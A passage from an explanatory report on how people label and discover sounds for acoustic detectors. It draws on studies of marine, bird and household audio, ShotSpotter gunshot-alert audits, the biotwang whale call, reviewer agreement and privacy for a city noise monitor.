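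Starting from one example of each sound, the team labelled 300 clips per detector, half of them positive, in less than two hours including training. The pulses are so rare that finding 150 positive clips by listening to random ones, at 4.8 seconds per clip, would take about 80 hours. This comparison is stronger evidence for the street monitor than the results for common birds.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
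|---|---|---|---|
| Falling tone | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Pulses, same deployment | 0.38 | 0.998 | 0.55 |
| Pulses, March 2021 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Precision is the share of flagged windows that contain the target, and recall is the share of target windows that the detector flags. So about half of the windows flagged for the tone contained it, and nearly two in five of those flagged for the pulses contained them. Bordoux and colleagues recommend using the detectors for pre-screening, with a person checking the results.

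AUROC did not reflect most of the improvement from extra labels. For the pulses, it was high from the start and stayed constant while precision rose, which is a reason for caution about the AUROCs from the reef and Christmas Island. If a detector ranks every target clip in the top 2% of the archive, its AUROC is at least 0.98. But if the target occurs in only 0.2% of clips, a reviewer who listens to that top 2% will still hear nine other clips for each correct one. Scores on clips set aside during labelling were also too high, because positives were far more common in those clips than they are at sea.

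The North Sea results conflict with the simulations on how to choose clips. Choosing clips from the two confident ends of the score range produced a detector with precision near zero, while choosing clips near the boundary between target and background worked. Bordoux and colleagues suggest that the confident positives shared some background noise, such as an echosounder, and that the confident negatives covered too little of the sea's variety. The strategies also differed, because the simulated version took only high-scoring clips, whereas the North Sea version used half its labels on obvious background. A mixture of high-scoring and borderline clips seems safer.

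The March 2021 recordings came from the same place and type of equipment as the training clips, but from another year and season. Bordoux and colleagues report that only recall fell. But the pulses were five times as common in that test set, which should have raised precision if false alarms had stayed equally frequent. Working back from the table, the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.4% to 1.8%. The detector therefore got worse in both ways, unlike the Christmas Island classifiers. (The paper itself gives a false-alarm rate for the original pulse test of about 1% in one place and under 2% in another, so these rates are uncertain.)

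### Checking one clip per night

Some questions can be answered without a classifier. In *The use of BirdNET embeddings as a fast solution to find novel sound classes*, Allen-Ankins, Hoefer and colleagues (2025) ranked three-second windows by their distance from an example call and checked only the nearest ones.

| Target | Clips checked | Time | Seconds per clip | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian house gecko | 3,286 | 3.5 hours | 3.8 | at 63 of 76 sites |
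| 47 classes of mammal and amphibian | 1,512 | 3.5 hours | 8.3 | 27 classes |
| Blue-winged parrot | 1,000 | 10 hours | 36 | at 9 of 10 sites |

For the gecko, a reviewer listened to the nearest clip from each site and night. For the mammals and amphibians, a reviewer listened to the clip nearest to each of 126 example calls at each of 12 sensors. The parrot search covered more than 360,000 hours of audio, and the top-ranked clip was a parrot at eight of the nine sites with parrots. The team still checked 100 clips per site to collect training data for a classifier. The classifier was useful because ranking by distance alone became unreliable once about 40% of the labelled parrot clips had been found, while the classifier stayed precise well beyond that.

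Reviewing pace varied almost tenfold. A reviewer checking for 47 classes has to keep many more sounds in mind than one listening for a gecko's loud, distinctive call. The parrot figure may include work other than listening to those 1,000 clips.

Checking the nearest clip can efficiently show that a species is present, but not that it is absent. The 20 classes that the reviewers did not find may have been silent, or their calls may have been in the second-nearest clip. A city could use the method to look for days when an excavator worked on each street, with reviewers checking one clip per microphone per day.

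### A controlled trial with 20 people

The most careful comparison is in Kim and Pardo's *A Human-in-the-Loop System for Sound Event Detection and Annotation* (2018). Twenty people each labelled two 12-minute tracks of overlapping office sounds, one with an ordinary editor and one with an interactive tool. They had 15 minutes per track to find 18 door knocks or 18 stretches of speech. Kim and Pardo balanced the order of the tools and tracks, so practice should not have favoured either tool.

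The interactive tool suggested five regions at a time. It ranked each unlabelled region s by

relevance(s) = d(s, n) / (d(s, n) + d(s, p)),

where n is the nearest region that the user had rejected, p is the nearest one that the user had accepted, and d is distance. A region 1 unit from an accepted one and 3 units from a rejected one scores 0.75. After each round, the tool gave more weight to the acoustic features that best separated accepted from rejected regions.

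In *I-SED*, their shorter first account of the trial, Kim and Pardo report that finding 80% of the events took an average of 347 seconds with the tool and 740 seconds without it. People with labelling experience gained about as much as those without.

The tool looked much better in a simulation of the same task. A perfect simulated reviewer found every event after checking only 17.5% of the audio, which would cut listening nearly sixfold. Real people had to click on each region, adjust its edges and replay the sound around it. Each second of audio they checked took on average 4.68 times as long as with the ordinary editor. The label savings reported in simulated studies would probably shrink in the same way with real reviewers. Kim and Pardo suggest longer excerpts and a single button that plays all five.

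Some participants also became bored or frustrated once they had found all the targets and the tool suggested only irrelevant regions. A reviewer for the street monitor would hear irrelevant clips for most of the day, since fewer than 2% of the clips in the example queue contain an unknown sound.

### Who found the first example

In nearly all these trials, someone already had an example of the target sound. Kim and Pardo supplied one, so their times don't include finding one. The BirdNET searches used calls from earlier studies or sound libraries as examples. For the North Sea recordings, the researchers picked each example after a quick look through the spectrograms.

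There was no existing list of fish sounds for the reef, so an expert looked through the spectrograms of 1,000 random one-minute files and grouped the sounds into nine types. The reported review times exclude this screening and cover only searching, classifying and validating. Even at ten seconds a file, the screening would have taken nearly three hours, about as long as all the reported labelling on the reef. It would also miss many rare sounds, because a sound that occurs in one minute out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample.

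The three birds on Christmas Island each needed a different approach. The team had no recordings of the local goshawk, so it searched with calls of the similar brown goshawk. It found three examples of the thrush by listening through recordings without automated help, which Dumoulin and colleagues describe as laborious. The first examples of the emerald dove were among the false alarms of a detector for the imperial pigeon.

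The emerald dove was the nearest thing to a discovery of an unexpected class. Something similar happened in the North Sea, where reviewers found types of sound that the original annotators had not listed. Bordoux and colleagues think that labelling borderline clips makes such finds likely, but they did not count the finds or compare the rate with random listening. In both cases, the reviewer had to notice that a clip was interesting as well as wrong, which could not have been recorded on a form with only "target" and "not target" as options.

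These trials are therefore good evidence that a person with one example can train a usable detector in less than an hour or two. They are much weaker evidence about identifying novel classes, because none of them used a novelty score to choose the first clip. If the monitor's queue did include a clip of an excavator, the city could reasonably expect a first detector the same afternoon.

### How often reviewers agree

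All these times assume the reviewer's answers are right. *Geo-ATBench* (2026) gives some indication of how far that holds for overlapping sounds. Ten listeners heard 579 clips and used a list of 28 sounds to tick every one they clearly heard. On average, their answers matched the majority's 97% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between listeners and corrects for chance, was only 0.486.

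The two figures differ because most boxes on such a form stay empty. The listeners ticked only about 4.5% of them, so a person who ticked nothing would match another listener on about 95% of the boxes. Alpha removes this effect. If all ten listeners ticked equally often, an alpha of 0.486 means that when one listener reported a sound, another reported it only about half the time:

0.486 × (1 − 0.045) + 0.045 ≈ 0.51.

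Reviewers seem to miss sounds more often than they report sounds that aren't there. *Crowdsourcing strong labels for sound event detection* (2021) compared the answers of online workers with known labels. When a majority of workers had to report a sound for it to count, 98% of the reported sounds were correct, but only 52% of those present were found. Accepting every sound that at least one worker reported raised the share found to 89% but lowered the share correct to 70%. With workers weighted by their estimated competence, 97% of the reported sounds were correct and 77% of those present were found. The competence estimates also suggested that 33 of the 680 workers had answered at random.

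A city could use both rules. A single report of an unfamiliar machine should be enough to have a second person listen, but two people should agree on a clip before it enters the training set. *FSD50K* (2020), a large collection of labelled sounds, required such agreement, partly because raters were unsure whether a faint sound behind a louder one counted as "present".

Reviewers agree less often when the labels are finer. In *Big data approaches to bovine bioacoustics*, two trained observers labelled 150 clips of cattle. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88 for nine broad categories and 0.70 for 48 narrower ones. Two reviewers will probably agree that a clip is a construction machine more often than they agree on which machine it is.

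Careful reviewers can still disagree. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) found that low agreement partly reflects how hard the task is, so more instruction may not help much. *LEAD Dataset* (2024) describes an experiment in which annotators corrected one another's labels and still disagreed after five rounds. It also cites evidence that asking annotators how confident they are improves the labels, and that annotators after the fifth are less useful.

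Fatigue is mostly unmeasured. Geo-ATBench split the work into short sessions spread over up to 14 days, but did not test whether accuracy fell within a session. None of the timed trials reports how accuracy changed over hours of listening. Their participants also heard many targets, and reviewers might not stay as alert through 877 clips that contain only 14 targets.

Instructions can also exclude unknown sounds from the labels. For *RealDESED* (2026), 645 annotators marked 15 classes of household sound and ignored everything else. The resulting labels are suitable for training a classifier on those classes, but they can't show which other sounds the annotators heard.

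### Grouping sounds that nobody can name

A reviewer may be sure that two clips contain the same sound without knowing what made it. The reef team gave its nine types working names such as "croak", "oink" and "wipe", and recorded the frequency range, duration and general shape of each. "Wipe", for example, is an arched tone of about 0.3 seconds between 100 and 600 hertz. The expert separated two types only when very confident that they differed.

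Those labels were useful even though they didn't identify species. The classifiers made an average of 483 confident detections a day on healthy reefs, 369 on restored ones and 72 on degraded ones. Two sound types, "pulse train" and "rattle", accounted for most of the difference. Pulse train resembles damselfish sounds, and rattle peaked in the evenings around the new moon, which is typical of spawning fish. Nobody confirmed either source, but biologists now know which sounds to investigate first.

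*Benchmarking Automated and Semi-Automated Vocal Clustering Methods* (2026) measured how consistently three experts grouped 1,454 zebra finch calls by sound and spectrogram appearance alone. Their agreement averaged 0.78 on the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings and gives 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. They disagreed mostly about short calls with no distinct features.

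Sorting one bird's calls by hand took about 90 minutes. Correcting groups that the experts had first outlined with software took 45 minutes, apparently not counting the outlining, and gave an agreement of 0.73. Fully automatic grouping matched the experts less well, at 0.62, so it was worth having the experts correct the calls that the software had put in the wrong group.

The study's guidelines would also suit a street monitor. Reviewers should tag a doubtful clip with every group it might belong to and keep groups separate if they are unsure, because merging two groups later is easier than splitting one, which requires listening to the clips again. If a reviewer hears two slightly different suction noises, the database can store them as "suction A" and "suction B" until someone checks at the trench whether one truck is making both.

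## What systems in service show

Nobody has labelled every sound that a deployed system picks up, so evaluators can count the sounds it reported and the misses that people noticed, but not the sounds that both the system and people missed. The examples below also differ in which parts of the loop they included.

| System | What picked out the sounds | Who identified them | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
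| Listen Learner, a home device | Clustering of similar sounds | The person in the room | The device learned each named sound |
| Rainforest survey tool | Several models, one of them looking for new species | Annotators working to a deadline | The models trained on the new labels |
| ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector | A gunfire classifier | Company staff, then police | No new classes |
| Search for the "biotwang", an ocean sound | People examining recordings | Scientists who also watched for whales | A detector searched the archive |

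### A home device that asks once

*Automated Class Discovery and One-Shot Interactions for Acoustic Activity Recognition* (Wu, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) describes Listen Learner, a research prototype from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University built from a small computer with four microphones. It starts without any recordings of the room. A pre-trained network turns each sound event into an embedding, and the system groups similar embeddings. The device then asks a person to name each group once, and a separate classifier for each group learns to recognise that sound.

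The grouping uses Ward's method, which starts with every clip on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. For groups A and B with n(A) and n(B) clips and means μ(A) and μ(B), the added spread is

n(A) × n(B) / (n(A) + n(B)) × ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖².

Suppose a kitchen has 20 clips of a tap and 20 of a kettle, with means 3 units apart. Merging the two groups would add 90 to the within-group sum of squares. Merging a single clip of a smoke alarm, also 3 units from the tap mean, into the tap group would add 8.6. If the software rejects merges that add more than 50, it keeps the kettle separate but groups the alarm with the tap. Ward's method therefore suits sounds that recur, such as a vacuum excavator that works outside for a week, better than sounds that occur once.

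In an apartment kitchen, the system had 97% precision and 87% recall on a "balanced" setting. In a trial across seven rooms in five buildings, it found an average of 9.9 classes per room on that setting and 41.9 on a more relaxed one. At one question per class, a reviewer would answer about 10 questions per room on the balanced setting and 42 on the relaxed one. Few rooms contain 42 distinct kinds of sound, so the relaxed setting probably split some sounds into several classes.

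Twelve people also tried different kinds of question. Nine preferred to confirm a guess, such as "was that a faucet?", and 11 wanted as few questions as possible. About 90% of classes had the right name after one question. Questions that offer a guess are easy to answer, but they may lead people to accept a wrong label. AppleInsider's *Siri may improve accuracy by mapping the room like a HomePod does* quotes an example in which the device suggests a blender and the user corrects it to a coffee machine. That user could see the machine, unlike a reviewer who receives a clip from a street.

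### A rainforest survey against the clock

XPRIZE Rainforest was a competition to measure biodiversity quickly. In the final, teams had 24 hours to survey 100 hectares of forest and another 48 hours to list the species they had found. One recorder running for 24 hours produces 28,800 three-second clips. A person spending 4.8 seconds on each clip would need 38 hours to hear them all, so a team with several recorders had to choose which clips to review.

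Kath, Troshani and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Biodiversity Monitoring*, describe the tool that the Brazilian team used. It cuts audio into three-second clips and separates each one into eight channels, using a network trained on Amazonian recordings. The annotator can then choose among four ways of picking the next clip:

- "Validate" offers clips that probably contain a species with fewer than five labels so far.
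- "Refine" offers clips about which the model is uncertain.
- "Discover" offers clips that probably contain some species but probably none already found.
- "Random" offers any clip.

"Discover" combines two models, one that estimates whether any species is calling and one that estimates which known species are. If the first gives a clip 0.9 and the second gives every known species less than 0.1, the clip is a good candidate for an unknown species. Gusts of wind should get a low score from the first model, so annotators are likely to waste less time on them than with a plain distance score. But a clip of a new frog calling behind a familiar bird may fail the second condition because of the bird. Separating the sounds could help if it puts the two animals on different channels, which the annotator can also listen to one by one.

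Annotators select the groups of animals they know, and the tool picks clips and lists species only from those groups. This avoids asking a bird specialist about frogs, but clips of an animal outside everyone's expertise may never reach the top of a queue. Annotators can skip clips or type in a new species. The "refine" and "discover" models train on all the labels, so the tool had every part of the loop.

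The Brazilian team came third among more than 300 entrants, according to DFKI. This is good evidence that people could use the tool under pressure, but the ranking reflects everything the team did. Kath and colleagues do not report how many species the team found with "discover", or how many it would have found by listening at random.

### Gunshot alerts and two rounds of checking

Gunshot detection services use human listeners on a much larger scale, but only for a fixed class. The best known is ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, describes how it works there. More than 2,000 sensors pick up possible gunfire, and software classifies the sounds. A company employee listens to the clip, inspects its waveform and confirms or changes the label, usually in less than a minute.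 Reviewers dismiss most clips, and police officers go to the locations of the rest.

Reviewers follow a confidential manual. According to NCJA's summary of a news report on it, they consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". A reviewer who hears an unfamiliar construction tool can dismiss it as non-gunfire, but identifying it is not part of the job. SoundThinking credits 15 years of "human augmented" data for the system's ability to tell gunfire from other noise, so reviewers' answers may well improve the classifier, but only at that task.

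It can be hard to confirm whether gunfire caused an alert. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 gunshot alerts. They found evidence of a shooting for 122, judged 47 unfounded and could not classify the other 771. If those judgements were right, gunfire caused between 13% and 95% of the alerts.

SoundThinking (2024) rejected the comptroller's use of the lower figure, arguing in its reply to the audit that shooters may collect their casings, revolvers don't eject any, and witnesses often refuse to talk. It also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it says anyone could recognise as gunfire. These are reasonable objections to treating all 771 alerts as false, but they don't show that most were real.

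SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy across its customers and a 0.5% false-positive rate. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which the company commissioned, reported 97.69% accuracy. The data come from clients' error reports, which the company then checks. Officers who find an empty street have little basis for reporting an error, so this method probably counts many unresolved alerts as correct. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) calls the technology untested.

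New York's contract uses yet another measure:

performance = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts. It did not detect 25 confirmed shootings (missed incidents), and its software or reviewers dismissed five more (false negatives). Its score was therefore 105/135, or 78%, against a target of 90%. The company could have reached the target by publishing another 165 alerts, even if every one had been a firework, because 270/300 is 90%. The New York City Comptroller later said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave the company an incentive to over-report.

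The same data show that human review can lose real detections. Manhattan had 156 missed incidents and 57 false negatives in 2022. The false negatives, more than a quarter of the known failures, were sounds that the system picked up and then dismissed, though the audit does not report how many of them a person dismissed.

The true number of missed shootings may be much larger than the known count. Police learn of a missed shooting from a 911 call or a patrol, yet SoundThinking cites a police estimate that 75% to 80% of gunfire in New York goes unreported to 911. If police learned of only 20% to 25% of Manhattan's misses, the true total for 2022 was between about 850 and 1,070 instead of 213. The performance rate would then fall from 88% to roughly 60%, even if all 1,518 alerts were real. This calculation is rough because people may report serious shootings more often than stray shots. But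 low reporting weakens both the evidence for the company's detection rate and the evidence against its alerts.

Audits elsewhere had similar problems. In Pittsburgh, the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) classed 63% of ShotSpotter alerts and 61% of 911 calls about gunfire as "productive". Those figures include cases that ended with "no report needed", which made up about 45% of all alerts and about 45% of all calls. Without these cases, the figures would be roughly 18% and 16%. They would still support the finding that alerts and calls perform about equally well, but they are weak evidence of how often either was right. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, Gettleman and Kendall's *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) concluded that accuracy could not be assessed at all, because the data did not distinguish false alarms from gunfire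 that left no evidence.

Cities still disagree about whether gunshot detection is worth buying. Detroit's City Council voted narrowly in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract (Kinchen, 2026, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*). Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract in December, although there is limited data to show that the technology works (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

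For a noise monitor, the more useful lesson is that checking an alert in person takes much longer than reviewing it. The first reviewer needs less than a minute, but in June 2023 New York officers spent an average of 31 minutes on each alert that they could not confirm or that proved unfounded, a total of 427 hours even if only one officer went each time. If a city sent an inspector to look for the source of every unfamiliar noise, a few false alarms would take up a morning. The inspector would often identify a source that nobody could name by ear, such as a vacuum excavator, but only if it was still there.

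### Ten years to name a whale call

In 2014, an underwater glider near the Mariana Islands in the Pacific recorded a sound that nobody could identify. *Bryde's whales produce Biotwang calls* describes how scientists traced its source. The call lasts about 3.5 seconds and has five parts, from a low moan at 30 hertz to a metallic twang that reaches 8,000 hertz. Its discoverers named it the "biotwang" and guessed that it came from a baleen whale, but they could not tell which species from the recordings alone.

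A 2018 ship survey of the same waters traced the biotwang call to Bryde's whales. Observers looked for whales while colleagues dropped floating microphones near the animals. *Bryde's whales produce Biotwang calls, which occur seasonally in long-term acoustic recordings* (2024) reports ten confirmed sightings of Bryde's whales with a microphone in the water, and nine of the ten recordings contained biotwangs. None of the groups included another species. Drifting recorders on the same survey picked up only 191 of the calls in about 1,800 hours at sea, although they were recording for less than half of that time, so hearing the call at nine of ten sightings by coincidence is very unlikely.

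Once the scientists knew the source, they had a reason to search old recordings. The US fisheries agency had kept almost 200,000 hours of audio from 13 sites, which would take nearly 23 years to play (NOAA Fisheries, *Hey, Google*, 2024). People marked every biotwang in three sets of recordings, and Google helped to train a detector on them. People then checked high-scoring clips in several rounds of active learning. To offset the bias from checking only clips the detector had picked, they also labelled randomly chosen segments of about an hour from every ten days of audio at four sites.

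The detector's AUROC at those four sites ranged from 0.959 to 0.992, with biotwangs as the positives. The team set thresholds for a false-positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, a continuous recording split into 75-second segments, as the team's were, would produce about 35 false detections a day. This matters little at Wake Island, where up to 78% of a day's recording time contained calls. At sites with few or no calls, false detections could outnumber real ones, so people checked the highest-scoring segments by hand. They confirmed a few calls at two more sites and none at the others.

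The search showed that the calls peak twice a year, which fits whales migrating past the recorders. The machine search took hours, by NOAA Fisheries' account, but it took ten years to get from the first recording to publication. The sound was not found by a novelty score, and identifying it required sightings as well as recordings. A city may need similar outside evidence, such as a camera image or a list of permits, to replace the label "suction A" with "vacuum excavator".

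### Speech in the review queue

Microphones that can pick up an excavator can also pick up conversations. In 2019, the Policing Project at New York University examined ShotSpotter's privacy risks at the company's request. The New York City Comptroller quotes the project's conclusion that the risks were "relatively limited", although sensors could capture nearby voices and someone could conceivably use them for deliberate surveillance. The project recommended storing less audio on the sensors, supervising access more closely and refusing requests and subpoenas for audio. The company says it adopted the recommendations.

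A detector of unknown sounds poses a greater risk than ShotSpotter, which looks for loud bangs. The example monitor's five classes don't include speech, so if it uses a novelty score, it may flag every conversation as an unknown sound and send it to a reviewer. In the New York recordings that Lindsey and colleagues used, speech occurred in 36% of clips. At that rate, one microphone would record speech in about 6,200 five-second windows a day. Playing the ten seconds on either side of a clip would let reviewers hear more of each conversation.

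The city could train the monitor to recognise speech and keep those clips out of the queue. If people talk near the excavator as often as anywhere else, this would also remove about six of the excavator's 17 windows a day. As a compromise, the city could show reviewers only the spectrograms of clips with speech, though this would make their labels somewhat less accurate.

Listen Learner could avoid part of the problem because it asks someone who has just heard the sound, whereas a remote reviewer needs a recording. But it needs a microphone that is always on, as *Listen Learner From Apple and CMU Raises Entirely New Privacy Concerns* (2020) notes. The device's owner can agree to that, but visitors may not know about it, and a city cannot ask everyone who walks past a street microphone for consent.

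Deleting recordings protects these people but prevents the kind of search that found old biotwangs. If the city erases its audio every month, it can't find out whether excavators worked on the street last year. Keeping only the embeddings would let the software rank old windows by similarity to a new example, but nobody could check the results by listening.

### Sounds that nobody flagged

None of these systems can measure how many unknown sounds it missed. An average of 9.9 discovered classes is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were in each room. The Brazilian team's species list has the same limitation, because nobody had a complete list of the animals calling in the forest. Random samples of unflagged audio can put a limit on the number missed, but they usually don't include the rarest sounds.

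An independent record of events can sometimes help estimate what share of them a monitor catches. For example, if the city's register lists 20 excavator visits to streets with microphones and the monitor flagged 12 of them, it catches about 60% of visits. The register must be independent of the monitor, though, and New York's gunshot data show how easily that condition can fail. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 89 (73%) also had a 911 call, a far higher share than the 20% to 25% of gunfire that people supposedly report. This is partly because police accept a 911 call as confirmation, so shootings that nobody reported were less likely to be counted.

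A register also covers only the machines that somebody thought to list. To find other sounds, people may have to search recordings without a target in mind. Scientists who searched this way through drifting-recorder data from the 2018 and 2021 Mariana surveys found another unfamiliar call, a night-time tone lasting about 0.6 seconds. *An unknown nocturnal call type in the Mariana Archipelago* (2023) compares it with the known sounds of whales, turtles and fish. Bryde's whales are a possible source, but nobody has yet recorded the call while watching the animal that makes it.
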